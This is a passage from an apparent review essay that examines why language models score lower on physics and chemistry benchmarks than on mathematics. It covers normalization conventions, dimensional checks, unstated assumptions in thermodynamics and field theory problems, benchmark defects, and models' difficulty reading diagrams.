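Spherical harmonics raise the same difficulty. These are standard patterns on a sphere that scientists add together to describe quantities such as the Earth's gravity or the shape of an electron's orbital. The simplest pattern is constant. In quantum mechanics, its value is usually 1/√(4π), or 0.282, which makes the integral of its square over the sphere equal to 1. In the study of the Earth's gravity, its value is often 1, which makes the average of its square equal to 1. The coefficient of this pattern for a uniform temperature of 10 degrees is 35.4 with the first normalization and 10 with the second, so a question that asks for the coefficient without stating the normalization has two correct answers.

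Scientific programming has many such choices, and they caused the most common kind of defect that Hu and colleagues found in SciCode. The test that required an optional last step was for a problem about splitting a matrix into two factors. The step reverses signs in both factors, and the reversals cancel in the product, so the answers with and without it are equally valid.

In other cases, the question is sound but the grader makes a mistake. An HLE-Physics problem asks for the force between the ends of a polymer chain. GPT-5.6-Sol gave the reference formula with a minus sign, and explained that the sign meant attraction. The reference solution gave only the size of the force. The original grader marked the model wrong, but the physicist who reviewed the case judged the two answers to be the same.

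Models can also get conventions wrong by themselves. On another HLE-Physics problem, GPT-5.6-Sol took a minus sign from a published paper in three of four attempts. The paper is correct, but it calculates a related quantity, and its sign does not apply to the quantity in the problem. This is the same mistake as copying a formula from a textbook that uses different definitions.

### What dimensional analysis can catch

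Scientists often check a formula by comparing dimensions, the combination of mass, length, time and other basic quantities in each term. Both sides of an equation must have the same dimensions, as must all the terms in a sum. For a pendulum of length L under gravitational acceleration g, √(L/g) has the right dimensions for the time of one swing, because length divided by acceleration is time squared. The inverted version, √(g/L), fails the check because its dimensions are one over time.

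The correct formula for the period of a pendulum is 2π√(L/g). A dimensional check cannot detect a missing 2π, because pure numbers have no dimensions. For a pendulum one metre long, the formula gives 2.01 seconds with the 2π and 0.32 seconds without it. The check also cannot detect a wrong sign, a missing ½ or the factor of four in the honeycomb problem.

A problem in CMPhysBench shows how this works in practice. A particle of mass M decays into two identical particles of mass m, and μ sets the strength of the interaction. The task is to find the average lifetime, which is

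τ = 8πM / (μ²√(1 − 4m²/M²)).

Gemini 2.5 Pro found this and then checked the dimensions. Particle physicists usually choose units in which the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant equal 1, so M, m and μ are all energies. M/μ² is therefore one divided by an energy, which in these units is a time. o3 left out a factor of two that arises because the two particles are identical. The calculation squares that factor, so o3 got 32π instead of 8π and a lifetime four times too long. Its formula would have passed the same dimensional check.

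o3's answer would have been right if the question had written the strength of the interaction as μ/2, another common choice. But the question wrote the interaction out in full, so the mistake was o3's. The honeycomb problem has the same factor of four and the opposite verdict, which a reviewer can reach only by reading the question.

Particle physics commonly uses units in which the speed of light equals 1, which weakens the dimensional check further. Lengths and times then have the same dimensions, so a formula that should contain the speed of light looks correct without it.

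Newer models still get numerical factors wrong. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8 made several such mistakes when Hu and colleagues withheld the expert's notes in the corrected SciCode. In a problem about light reflected straight back from a layered material, the models used the light's momentum, k, instead of the momentum it transfers, 2k. In a simulation of moving particles, they made isolated slips such as halving a half-step twice. Dimensional analysis would not catch either kind of mistake, and a code interpreter would run both programs without an error.

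Other checks can find mistakes of this kind, but each depends on the problem. Hu and colleagues could tell that a SciCode reference solution had a wrong sign because the resulting matrix, which should describe a rotation, did not preserve lengths. For the CMPhysBench problems, Wang and colleagues suggest that models check dimensions, conservation laws and limiting cases as they write. By their count, checking dimensions would address about 1% of o3's errors.

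### How much of the gap each failure can explain

Arithmetic errors lower scores in both science and mathematics, so they widen the gap between the subjects only if they lower science scores more. They may do so because scientific answers are often decimals that require several numerical steps, and the effect will certainly look larger if a model has Python for the mathematics test but no tools for the physics test. Arithmetic errors could have added tens of points to the gap for GPT-4o. For GPT-5.6-Sol, they could have added at most the 5 to 10 points that it lost without tools, and the mistakes that Ansari and colleagues describe suggest that the true figure is much lower.

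Unit conversion can explain even less of the gap. Unit errors account for 1% of the labels in CMPhysBench, which probably understates the problem, but the experiment that switched units to provoke such errors lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by only two points and GPT-5.2's by eight. Units may have lowered scores more through marking, if marking programs such as DOoM's rejected correct answers given in a different unit.

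Of the three, conventions probably account for the most lost marks, although many of those losses don't reflect the model's ability. The size of the effect depends on the test. In CritPt, repairing or dropping every question with defective wording raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by five points, and only some of those defects involved conventions. In SciCode, the same model scored 23%, partly because of the 77 defects involving conventions, and later scored 92%.

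GPT-6 Astra answered 49 of 50 TheoPhysEval questions correctly, which suggests that errors in arithmetic, units and conventions can nearly disappear when the questions are carefully written and the model has the right tools.

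## Choosing assumptions the problem does not state

Even a question that states its units and conventions cannot list everything the solver should ignore. Someone who asks for the period of a pendulum usually expects the answer given by 2π√(L/g), which ignores the air and the weight of the string and assumes a small swing. The true period is only about 0.05% longer than this if the pendulum starts 5 degrees from the vertical, but 18% longer if it starts at 90 degrees.

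Physicists learn through practice which effects to neglect, which limit applies and when a formula stops holding, and they rarely write this tacit knowledge into a question. People who write mathematics tests try to include every assumption, so a model that lacks tacit knowledge should lose more marks in science than in mathematics.

### Thermodynamics problems since 2024

Wrong assumptions were a common error in some early tests. Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues (2025), in *Using large language models for solving thermodynamic problems*, gave five models 22 new problems, three times each. Thirteen were simple problems in which a gas in a closed container changes from one state to another, and nine were advanced problems with more steps or several connected devices. Specialists marked the working as they would in an exam and sorted every half-point lost into one of six kinds of error.

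On the simple problems, GPT-4 lost 37 half-points and GPT-4o lost 40. Wrong assumptions accounted for 23 of GPT-4's and 21 of GPT-4o's, while numerical errors accounted for only two and eight. Both models could run Python. Llama 3.1 and Le Chat, which could not, lost more to arithmetic than to wrong assumptions.

Problem 12 was the hardest of the simple set. It describes an adiabatic process, in which no heat enters or leaves the gas, but does not say that the process is reversible, which would require it to be gradual and free of friction. All five models assumed the process was reversible in all three attempts.

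The final temperature of a compressed gas can depend on whether the compression is reversible. Suppose a gas like air starts at 300 K in an insulated cylinder and its pressure doubles. If the compression is reversible, the final temperature is 300 × 2^(0.4/1.4), or 366 K. That formula does not apply if a weight added to the piston suddenly doubles the external pressure. In that case, the work done on the gas equals the energy it gains, so the final temperature T satisfies 2.5(T − 300) = 600 − T, which gives 386 K.

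The error counts may exaggerate how often models made wrong assumptions. Problem 12 was worth 4.5 points, so a model that failed it three times could lose up to 27 half-points. This problem could account for most of the half-points that GPT-4 and GPT-4o lost to wrong assumptions. But the same mistake recurred in two advanced problems. In one of them, Llama 3.1 described a process as irreversible but used the formula for a reversible one "to get an estimation". Across the advanced set, GPT-4o lost 71 half-points to wrong assumptions and 156 to losing track of the problem.

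Reasoning models soon did better. OpenAI's o1-preview tried Problem 12 three times and earned 0.5, 4.5 and 3 points. In April 2025, Loubet, Zittlau and colleagues gave o3 a university exam that 90 students had just taken (*Superstudent intelligence in thermodynamics*, 2025). It outscored all 90, more than half of whom failed. Most of the marks were for analysing the problem and setting up the equations, so a wrong assumption would have lost many marks. However, the exam had only three problems.

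Models still struggled with irreversible processes in August 2025. For *From Canonical to Complex*, Geißler, Bien and colleagues (2025) wrote 50 multiple-choice questions whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions, such as the belief that every adiabatic process is reversible. On the 33 questions without diagrams, the best of 19 models scored 88% and the average was 67%. Apart from reading diagrams, the models' main weakness was processes that are irreversible or happen at a finite speed. Yet GPT-5 solved all 26 SciBench calculations that Geißler and colleagues identified as covering similar topics. A model can apparently do well on standard calculations without reliably recognizing when their assumptions hold.

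In March 2026, *ThermoQA* documented a similar mistake. The usual formula for the temperature of a gas after a reversible adiabatic change assumes that its heat capacity is constant, but some questions require it to vary with temperature. For air that starts at 1,400 K and expands to a tenth of its pressure, the usual formula gives 725 K, while standard tables give about 788 K. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently used the usual formula despite the instruction, and scored 69.7% and 48.4% on the two kinds of gas-turbine cycle affected. Not every strong model had this problem, since Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 93.7% on a group of hard cycles that includes both kinds. The questions stated the assumption, so Gemini's mistake did not come from a lack of tacit knowledge.

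### Familiar results in quantum field theory

The same habit appears in much harder physics. In *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models in October 2026 on 75 problems in quantum field theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces. The problems range from graduate level to early research, and each has a formula as its answer. A program checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to the reference solution. If it cannot confirm this, Claude Opus 5 judges the answer.

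GPT-6.1 Sol scored 100% and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 98.7%, which is one miss. Twelve models scored above 95%, while the much older GPT-4o scored 57.3%. These scores depend heavily on the judge model, because the program alone accepted only 68% of GPT-6.1 Sol's answers and 72% of Claude Opus 5.5's. The judge seems reliable, since its marks matched those of three specialists on 98% of 60 sampled responses.

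Claude Opus 5 also sorted the failures into four classes:

- *Conceptual errors* use the wrong physics or method.
- *Calculation errors* use a suitable method but contain a slip, such as a lost factor or sign.
- *Strong-prior errors* replace what the question specifies, or what the model itself derived, with a familiar textbook result.
- *Instruction-following errors* do not give the requested answer in the requested form. An example is giving m² when the question asks for m.

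The table compares the stronger and weaker halves of the 39 models. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the shares and the models' scores.

| Class of error | Share of failures, weaker half | Share of failures, stronger half | Failures per model, weaker half | Failures per model, stronger half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | 47% | 23% | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Calculation | 19% | 22% | 4.5 | 0.8 |
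| Strong prior | 13% | 23% | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| Instruction following | 21% | 32% | 5.1 | 1.2 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that conceptual errors become uncommon as models improve, while strong models still miscalculate, substitute familiar results and answer a different question from the one asked. The estimates support the first part, since the stronger models make about a thirteenth as many conceptual errors. But the other errors also become rarer, by a factor of roughly four to six, and make up a larger share of failures only because conceptual errors fall faster.

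Some of the remaining failures are errors in following instructions rather than in physics. Claude Sonnet 5 solved one problem correctly but got no credit because it did not put its answer in the box that the prompt required. Instruction-following errors are the largest class of failure among the stronger models. The specialists checked whether answers were correct but not whether the judge had classified each failure correctly.

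One of Kimi K3's answers shows how a familiar result can replace a correct one. The problem concerns a theory with an electric charge Q and a magnetic charge g, and asks for the conserved quantity that goes with a certain symmetry. The size of that quantity depends on how one scales the symmetry transformation, and the question fixes the scale. Kimi K3 derived the correct answer,

Q/e + θeg/8π²,

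where e is the strength of the interaction and θ is another constant of the theory. It then multiplied everything by e, because physicists usually choose a scale that makes the first term the electric charge itself. Its final answer was Q + θe²g/8π², which is wrong for the scale in the question. If the question had left the scale open, the conventional choice would have been reasonable.

Models can also earn marks by relying on familiar results. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 had to derive the central charge, which depends on a parameter λ. Its working implied a value of 2 for every λ, but it gave the correct formula and said that many references confirm it. Averaged over all the models, 7.2% of correct answers came with working that did not support them. This figure is rough, because the specialists agreed with the judge on only 73% of such cases.

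### Invented physical worlds

A test can make textbook results useless by changing the laws of physics. Zhang (2026) did this in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, which evaluated Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had five trials in each of three worlds.

A trial has four stages. The model reads 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and proposes rules that explain them all. It then rewrites the rules so that someone else could apply them, and uses them to predict what will happen in new situations. Finally, it checks its work for errors. Each stage runs in a new session that contains only the final text of earlier stages. Two judge models mark the results, and a person settles their disagreements.

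| World | Main rule | Trials passed |
|---|---|---|
| F = mv | Force equals mass times velocity, so a steady push gives a steady speed and motion stops when the push ends | 6 of 15 |
| Aristotelian | Heavier things fall faster, and each substance moves towards its natural place | 6 of 15 |
| Decay World | Every measurable quantity loses 1% of its value per second | 0 of 15 |

To pass, a model had to succeed at each of the first three stages. In the first two worlds, its list of rules also had to be concise and well organised. GPT-5.5 got the physics right in all five trials of the F = mv world but failed three of them because its rules were poorly organised. If only the physics had counted, the three models would have passed 9 of the 15 trials. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a more serious error in four of its five trials, where it went back to the real law, in which force equals mass times acceleration.

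None of the models' 45 numerical predictions in the F = mv world had the right direction of change but the wrong size. In Decay World, 37 of 60 predictions were correct. The other 23 had the right direction but the wrong size, most often because the model assumed it was energy that lost 1% per second.

For example, in one Decay World observation, a weight on a spring swings 10 cm at first and 3.7 cm after 100 seconds, which matches a swing that shrinks by 1% per second (10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 3.7). The energy of a spring is proportional to the square of its swing, so if the energy fell by 1% per second, the swing would shrink by only about 0.5% per second and would still be 6 cm after 100 seconds. Starting from energy makes sense in the real world, where friction drains it, but the observations rule out a 1% energy loss per second in Decay World.

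Zhang takes this as evidence that models reason well about the direction of a change but poorly about its size. The evidence about direction is weak, because nearly everything in Decay World shrinks, so the direction is easy to guess. The zero pass rate also makes performance look worse than the 62% accuracy on numerical predictions does, because one wrong prediction fails a trial. Five trials per model are too few to rank the models.

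Some of the marking also relied on unstated assumptions. In the Aristotelian world, Claude Opus 4.7 failed a trial because it predicted how a feather would fall in a chamber without air. The expected answer was that, as Aristotle believed, such a chamber cannot exist. But none of the eight conditions that the model's rules had to meet mentions a vacuum, so the model may have had no way to infer this.

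The models rarely identified the assumptions they had added. Judged on the physics alone, at least one of the first three stages contained an error in 30 of the 45 trials. In 22 of those, the model's review found no error.

### Questions that a strong model keeps missing

Real physics questions can also lead a strong model to make an unjustified assumption. After Ansari and colleagues corrected six physics benchmarks, GPT-5.6-Sol still mostly missed 45 of the 462 questions, including 19 in HLE-Physics. Some of the 45 involve such an assumption.

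On some questions, the model solved a closely related problem instead. In the vacuum-diagram problem, for example, it added up the reciprocals of the factors when the question asked for the sum of the factors. In all four attempts at a problem about sodium light passing through two slits, it used a wavelength that the question explicitly excluded, though the rest of the physics was right.

On other questions, the model's conclusion held for only some of the cases the question allowed. One CMT-Benchmark question asks about electrons on a lattice, where a parameter t sets how easily they hop from site to site. In all four attempts, the model accepted the claim that the system is a superconductor. The question explicitly allows t to be zero, and then the electrons can still pair but cannot move, so no current can flow. In all four attempts at a CritPt problem, the model left out the complex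 phase of certain parameters, which can change the sign of the result. In one of them, it explicitly assumed that the parameters were real numbers.

The model also applied correct results where they do not hold. In an HLE-Physics problem, a projectile explodes in flight. The fragments' centre of mass follows the path the intact projectile would have taken, but only until the first fragment lands. All four attempts applied this rule to the places where the fragments land.

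Suppose a projectile is 20 metres above the ground, moving horizontally at 10 metres per second, and gravity is 10 m/s². If it stayed intact, it would land 2 seconds later, 20 metres further on. Instead, it explodes into equal halves. The explosion gives one half an upward speed of 15 metres per second and the other the same speed downward, without changing their horizontal speed. The lower half lands after 1 second, 10 metres on, and the upper half after 4 seconds, 40 metres on. The average of the two landing points is 25 metres, not 20. The shortcut of using the intact projectile's landing point as the average works if the halves land at the same time, but a solver cannot assume that they do.

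### Tacit knowledge or a defective question

An unstated assumption is tacit knowledge if every specialist would make it, and a model that fails to make it has made an error. If specialists would disagree about the assumption, the question is defective. For example, most physicists would ignore air resistance in the pendulum problem, but they would not all write the spins in the magnetic lattice problem the same way.

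The auditors counted a question as defective if a solver could not unambiguously infer what it left unstated, but what a solver can infer depends on their training. On the four benchmarks where the auditors reviewed only failures, they did not count a failure against the model if the question was defective, even if the model had also reasoned badly.

A UGPhysics question shows how hard it can be to decide whether the model or the question is at fault. In it, a spring pulls a particle back towards its resting position while a resistive force slows it down. At a certain critical resistance, the particle settles as fast as it can without overshooting. The question is whether the particle could ever return to its resting position more quickly with less resistance. The reference answer is no, and GPT-5.6-Sol answered yes. With less resistance, the particle can reach the resting position sooner,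 but it then overshoots. The reviewer blamed the question because it does not mention overshooting. Another physicist might say that "return" here plainly means "return and stay", and that a good student would know this.

The auditors judged similar oversights differently in two CMT-Benchmark questions. In one, they blamed the model for overlooking the zero-hopping case. In the other, about the quantum Ising model, GPT-5.6-Sol accepted a statement that is true only when a certain magnetic field is absent, but the auditors blamed the question. The difference is defensible because the first question explicitly allows zero hopping, while the second leaves it unclear whether the statement must hold for every field. A stricter reviewer could still have counted both as model errors.

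In 19 of the 196 cases that two people reviewed, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. Even if all 19 were counted as model errors, such errors would account for at most 31 of the 250 rejected answers (12%), up from 12 (5%). The model's corrected score would change most in HLE-Physics, where it could fall by about eight points.

CritPt gives a more direct measure. GPT-5.6-Sol's score was only about five points lower with the original wording, at 82.6%. If the model had solved all 35 sound questions and no others, it would have scored 62.5%. It must therefore have found the intended answer to at least half of the 21 defective questions, which suggests that it has a good deal of tacit knowledge.

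Moving the line could matter more for CMT-Benchmark, where repairs raised the model's score from 61.0% to 87.2%. But some of these repairs corrected wrong reference solutions, which tacit knowledge would not help a solver reach. The 26-point rise is therefore an upper limit on the effect of moving the line.

These choices change the measured gap between the subjects. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 83.0% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. If missing assumptions count as defects, it scores about four points higher than that on both physics tests. If they count as tacit knowledge, its CritPt score is level with its mathematics score, and its CMT-Benchmark score could be up to 22 points lower. The tests are not matched in difficulty, so the size of the shift is more informative than the gaps.

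Repairing questions also removes part of what makes physics different from mathematics, because the solver no longer has to work out what to assume. Liu and colleagues read Claude Sonnet 5's answers to their draft questions to find missing assumptions and unclear conventions, then stated these explicitly in the final versions. This makes the marking fairer, but scores near 100% on such questions show only that models can carry out a well-specified calculation, and are much weaker evidence that models can specify one.

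A better way to judge the questions would be to have several specialists answer each one in its original wording, without seeing the reference solution. A question would be a fair test of tacit knowledge if they all made the same assumption, and would need repair otherwise. Each CritPt and CMT-Benchmark question had only one reviewer, so the audit cannot show how often specialists would have agreed.

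## Diagrams, graphs and spatial reasoning

A science question may give essential information only in a picture. For example, a question that asks for the current from the battery "in the circuit shown" cannot be answered without the drawing. The mathematics tests that researchers usually compare with science tests put nearly everything in words and formulas, so a model that reads pictures poorly loses more marks in science.

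Scientists draw diagrams to show at a glance how the parts of a system connect, which may take many sentences to describe. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, point out that a physics diagram can define the system, while other figures only illustrate the text. Science tests vary in how much they use images. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEEPHYS*, counted 1,958 images for the 2,334 physics problems in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, but only 28 for the 230 physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and none in GPQA.

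### What a model has to get from a picture

A model has to recognise the structure in a diagram, read the values and attach each value to the right object. Suppose a diagram shows a 12-volt battery connected to a 2-ohm resistor, after which the wire splits into two branches with resistors of 3 and 6 ohms. The two branches together act like a single 2-ohm resistor, so the total is 4 ohms and the battery supplies 3 amperes. Each kind of misreading gives a different answer:

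| Reading of the diagram | Total resistance | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 ohms | 3 A |
| Wrong structure: all three resistors in a row | 11 ohms | 1.09 A |
| Wrong value: 8 ohms instead of 6 | 4.18 ohms | 2.87 A |
| Right values in the wrong places: 2 and 6 swapped | 7.2 ohms | 1.67 A |

Chemistry problems can also require reading diagrams and graphs. In a drawing of a molecule, an unlabelled corner represents a carbon atom, a solid wedge represents a bond pointing towards the viewer, and a dashed wedge represents a bond pointing away. A reader who confuses the two wedges may end up with the mirror image of the molecule. In a spectrum, the reader must locate each peak and work out which atoms produced it. Models scored poorly on molecular structure in earlier tests, but it is unclear from those scores whether they had trouble with the reading or with the chemistry.

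### The same problem in four forms

SeePhys Pro, a test from May 2026, measures the effect of pictures by keeping the physics fixed. Xiang and colleagues took 1,000 problems from textbooks, examinations and olympiads, and annotators redrew each in four forms:

- *Level 1:* The text describes everything.
- *Level 2:* A picture shows the structure, such as the wiring of a circuit, and the text gives the values.
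- *Level 3:* The picture also contains the labels and values.
- *Level 4:* The whole problem is a single image, with its text in handwriting.

The table gives results for some of the 15 models and for 100 Chinese high-school students. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the students worked on a sample of 200 problems, so small differences in their scores mean little.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Correct at all four |
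|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 64.1% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30.3% | 47.8% | 37.8% | 35.4% | 12.8% |
| Average of 15 models | 49.2% | 46.1% | 38.7% | 35.8% | 21.4% |
| Students | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.0% | 49.0% |

Moving the structure into the picture lowered the average score by 3.0 points. Moving the labels and values into it lowered the score by another 7.4 points, and turning the whole problem into an image lowered it by 2.9. Xiang and colleagues conclude that models have the most trouble reading quantities and attaching them to the right objects.

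The averages somewhat exaggerate this difference. Qwen3.5-9B gained 17.5 points when the structure moved into the picture, which is hard to explain by how well it reads diagrams. Without that model, the average score fell 4.5 points when the structure moved and 7.3 when the values moved. The main conclusion still holds, because all 15 models lost points when the values moved. The drop at the last step is less general, because two Claude models account for more than half of it.

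In one Level 3 problem, the model read an angle correctly from the picture but misused it. A charged particle enters a magnetic field of width d at right angles to the field's edge. The field bends its path into an arc of radius r, and if the path turns through an angle θ before the particle leaves, then d = r sin θ. The particle's speed is qBr/m, where q is its charge, B is the strength of the field and m is its mass. The reference solution, 2√3qBd/3m, corresponds to a turn of 60 degrees. The model took the 60 degrees as the angle between the path and the edge of the field, which makes the turn 30 degrees and the speed 1.7 times the correct value.

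### Consistency across the four forms

Four-way consistency is the share of problems that a model solves at all four levels. GPT-5.4 solved 67.4% of the problems as text but only 32.6% at all four levels. Consistency cannot exceed the lowest of the four scores, which is 53.0% for GPT-5.4. If the model's success at each level were independent of its success at the others, consistency would be about 13%.

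Chance probably accounts for some of the inconsistency. GPT-5.4 solved 539 of 800 problems as text. Based on the published percentages, it solved about 349 of those again at Level 4, and about 75 it had failed as text. Pictures may have helped with some of the 75, but a model's answers also vary between attempts. Running the text version again would show how often its answers change without pictures. Chance is a poor explanation for the net loss of about 115 problems, because it should produce about as many gains as losses.

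The students did slightly better with pictures than without, so the text versions were not simply easier. They were also nearly as consistent as their scores allowed. However, a student who saw the same problem in more than one form could have repeated an earlier answer.

### Training with blacked-out pictures

Practice on problems with diagrams might seem an obvious remedy. Xiang and colleagues tested it on small models, using reinforcement learning on about 8,000 physics problems that another model had selected because they need the picture. In a control run, they replaced every training picture with a black rectangle. They then tested the models with normal pictures. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-4B:

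| | Level 1 | Level 4 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.9% | 6.4% | 3.5 |
| After training with pictures | 18.3% | 10.8% | 7.5 |
| After training with black rectangles | 20.9% | 13.0% | 7.9 |

The model improved at least as much without the pictures as with them. The reward depends only on the final answer, and the text of a problem often contains clues to that answer, such as the answer options or the wording of a standard exercise. When Xiang and colleagues removed the text as well, the gains almost disappeared.

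Neither kind of training seems to have much changed how well the model reads pictures, even though the difference between the levels grew. Its Level 4 score was 65% of its Level 1 score before training, 59% after training with pictures and 62% after training without them. Larger models may learn more from pictures than the small ones in this experiment, but the results show that a higher score on a test with diagrams can come from better physics or better guessing.

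### Replacing pictures with descriptions

If a model's difficulty lies in reading the picture, a good written description should raise its score. The first SeePhys test, from 2025, has 2,000 problems that range from middle school to PhD qualifying exams and include 21 types of diagram. Experts judged that 75% of the problems need the picture. These are three models' scores on those problems, with captions written by o4-mini:

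| Model | Text and picture | Text and caption | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.0% | 40.3% | 32.0% |
| o4-mini | 46.5% | 40.5% | 29.9% |
| GPT-4o | 17.1% | 15.9% | 10.1% |

Captions helped less than pictures, so these models evidently got useful information from the pictures that the captions left out. The last column is surprising, because nobody should be able to solve these problems without the picture. The models may have guessed a standard diagram from the text or seen the problem in training, and the experts may have misclassified some problems.

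Wang and colleagues found the opposite in PhysUniBench, their set of undergraduate problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when captions by GPT-4o replaced the pictures, especially in mechanics and atomic physics, and even short captions helped. But with pictures, it scored only 26.9% on the multiple-choice questions, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A fault in how the test presented the questions or extracted the answers could have contributed to this low score.

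The quality of the captions makes a large difference. *Multimodal Reasoning for Science* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested o3 on a sample of 200 SeePhys problems. The model scored 55.5% with the pictures, 32.0% with GPT-4o's captions instead, and 57.0% with its own captions. Captions that followed a fixed template raised the best score to 61.5%, and adding the picture, a standard answer format and a review by a second model raised it to 66.0%. The PhysUniBench result is harder to generalise because GPT-4o's captions worked so badly here.

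Liang and colleagues also tried captions on MathVerse, a set of geometry problems with diagrams. On one part of it, Claude Opus 4 scored 60.2% with the picture alone and 85.5% with both the picture and a caption by o3. Some of this gain may come from captions that include part of the solution, rather than from better reading of the diagrams. Still, models seem to have trouble with diagrams in mathematics too. Diagrams lower science scores relative to mathematics scores mainly because fewer mathematics tests use them.

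The winning entry in a 2026 competition based on SeePhys Pro scored almost the same on problems given as pictures as on problems given as text. In *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*, Kwak, Jo and colleagues (2026) had one model convert each diagram into a written description and into SVG, a text format that lists shapes and their coordinates. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved the problem separately, and the system chose among their answers.

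Converting the image raised the score on Level 4 problems from 54.0% to 77.5% but helped little at Levels 2 and 3. The complete system scored 80.5% at Level 1 and 78.0% at Level 3. Kwak and colleagues used a different model for each job, so their result shows that the information in the pictures is recoverable, but not that any one model can recover it and solve the problem unaided.

### Newer models

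Some tests suggest that the strongest models already read ordinary physics diagrams well. Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *Using Large Language Models in Physics Education*, wrote 15 university-level questions that require the diagram to answer. In late 2025, they ran each model three times on each question and marked the working by hand, giving partial credit.

| Model | Classical mechanics | Quantum mechanics | Electromagnetism |
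|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 81.5% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | 95.8% | 95.1% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 100% | 96.3% | 100% |

One question shows a horizontal force on a block that rests on a slope. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes treated the force as parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook exercises. On a 30-degree slope, only 87% of a horizontal force acts along the surface, and the force also presses the block into the slope. The two newer models read the direction correctly.

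The improvement is real, but the test is easy. GPT-4o scored above 80% on it, compared with 21.9% on SeePhys. Partial credit probably explains some of that difference. The test also has only 15 questions, which cannot cover many kinds of diagram.

Spatial reasoning can fail even when there is little to read, as a question from an earlier part of the study shows. Models had to give the direction of an induced current, which physicists find with the right-hand rule, by pointing the thumb and fingers along directions in space. Almost every early model earned 10 of the 11 marks and lost the one for direction, and Donaldson and colleagues found that newer models still got it right only some of the time. The spatial mistakes in the astronomy olympiad were similar, and a caption cannot fix mistakes of this kind.

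Models still make many errors on harder question sets. *OmniPhys* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 15,246 questions from Chinese schools and universities. On questions with a fixed answer, Gemini 3 Pro scored 81.7% for its answers and GPT-5.2 scored 64.2%. The team also ran a difficult tenth of the test with and without pictures. Gemini 3 Pro got both the answer and the working fully right on 25.8% of these questions with pictures and 15.9% without. GPT-5.2 did worse with pictures, getting 2.8% fully right compared with 5.8% without.

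GPT-5.2 scored lower with pictures than without them. The pictures may have harmed it, but the choice of questions could also explain the difference. Chen and colleagues picked questions that five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, had tended to fail. If the models saw the pictures in those first attempts, this selection would lower their scores with pictures more than their scores without them. Gemini 3 Pro's gain with pictures is more convincing because it occurred despite this bias.

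The team also asked image generators to add to physics diagrams, for example by drawing a ray of light through a lens. Human graders gave the best generator 0.29 out of 1. GPT-5.1, used as an automatic judge, gave the same generator 0.73, so it evidently missed many errors in the drawings.

In chemistry, strong models from the second half of 2026 still lose points when they have to read images. *ChemArgus* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) paired every image in a set of competition-level problems with a description of what a competent reader would learn from it. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max scored 6.5 to 7.7 points lower with the images than with the descriptions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 2.0 points higher. Difficulty reading images explains only a small part of the low scores on this test, since GPT-5.6-Sol earned 23.2% of the marks when it solved whole problems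 in one pass. Guo and colleagues tried draft problems on models before choosing the final set, which probably made the test harder for models.

### Text shown as an image

Models can lose points even when the image contains nothing but the text of the question. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (November 2026) reports that three recent open models scored on average 2.5 points lower in mathematics (MATH-500) and 7.5 points lower in science (GPQA-Diamond) when the questions came as images.

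The subject that images harm more depends on whether one compares points lost or failure rates, because the mathematics scores were already near the maximum. One of the models, Gemma 4 31B, fell from 96.7% to 94.0% in mathematics and from 76.1% to 66.0% in science. Its failure rate therefore rose by about 80% in mathematics and about 40% in science.

Misreading the words does not seem to be the main reason models score lower when questions are shown as images. In a test of a smaller model on MATH-500, the model could correctly copy out the text of 92% of the image problems it got wrong, although it would have failed some of those problems as text too. *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaces some of the words in a question with pictures, also found that longer inputs do not explain the drop in scores. The drop was smaller for reasoning models.

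### How much of the gap pictures can explain

In SeePhys Pro, the average score was 10.5 points lower at Level 3 than at Level 1. If half of the problems in a science test needed pictures of this kind and the rest were pure text, having to read the pictures would lower the average model's score by about five points. The drop would be larger for Claude Opus 4.7, which lost 17.5 points between the two levels, and smaller for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 4.5.

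Some tests, such as DOoM and the physics sets that Ansari and colleagues audited, contain no pictures, so pictures cannot explain any of the gap on them. Every problem in PhysElite has a diagram, yet the text-only o3-mini came third, which suggests that much of the other models' difficulty was not with the diagrams.

Conversely, high scores on text problems are weak evidence of skill with images. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on TheoPhysEval, for example, came from written problems, so a scientist who wants the model to work from circuit diagrams or plotted spectra would need to test it on those separately.

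## Long computations with no cheap way to check the result

By late 2026, the strongest models solved nearly all well-posed, text-only physics problems with short, known answers. Research calculations, by contrast, can run for hours on specialist software, and usually nobody knows the result in advance. Models still score low on tests that imitate this work. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 25% on FrontierScience's research set. One possible reason is that a wrong simulation is much harder to detect than a wrong proof.

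### Checked proofs and unchecked simulations

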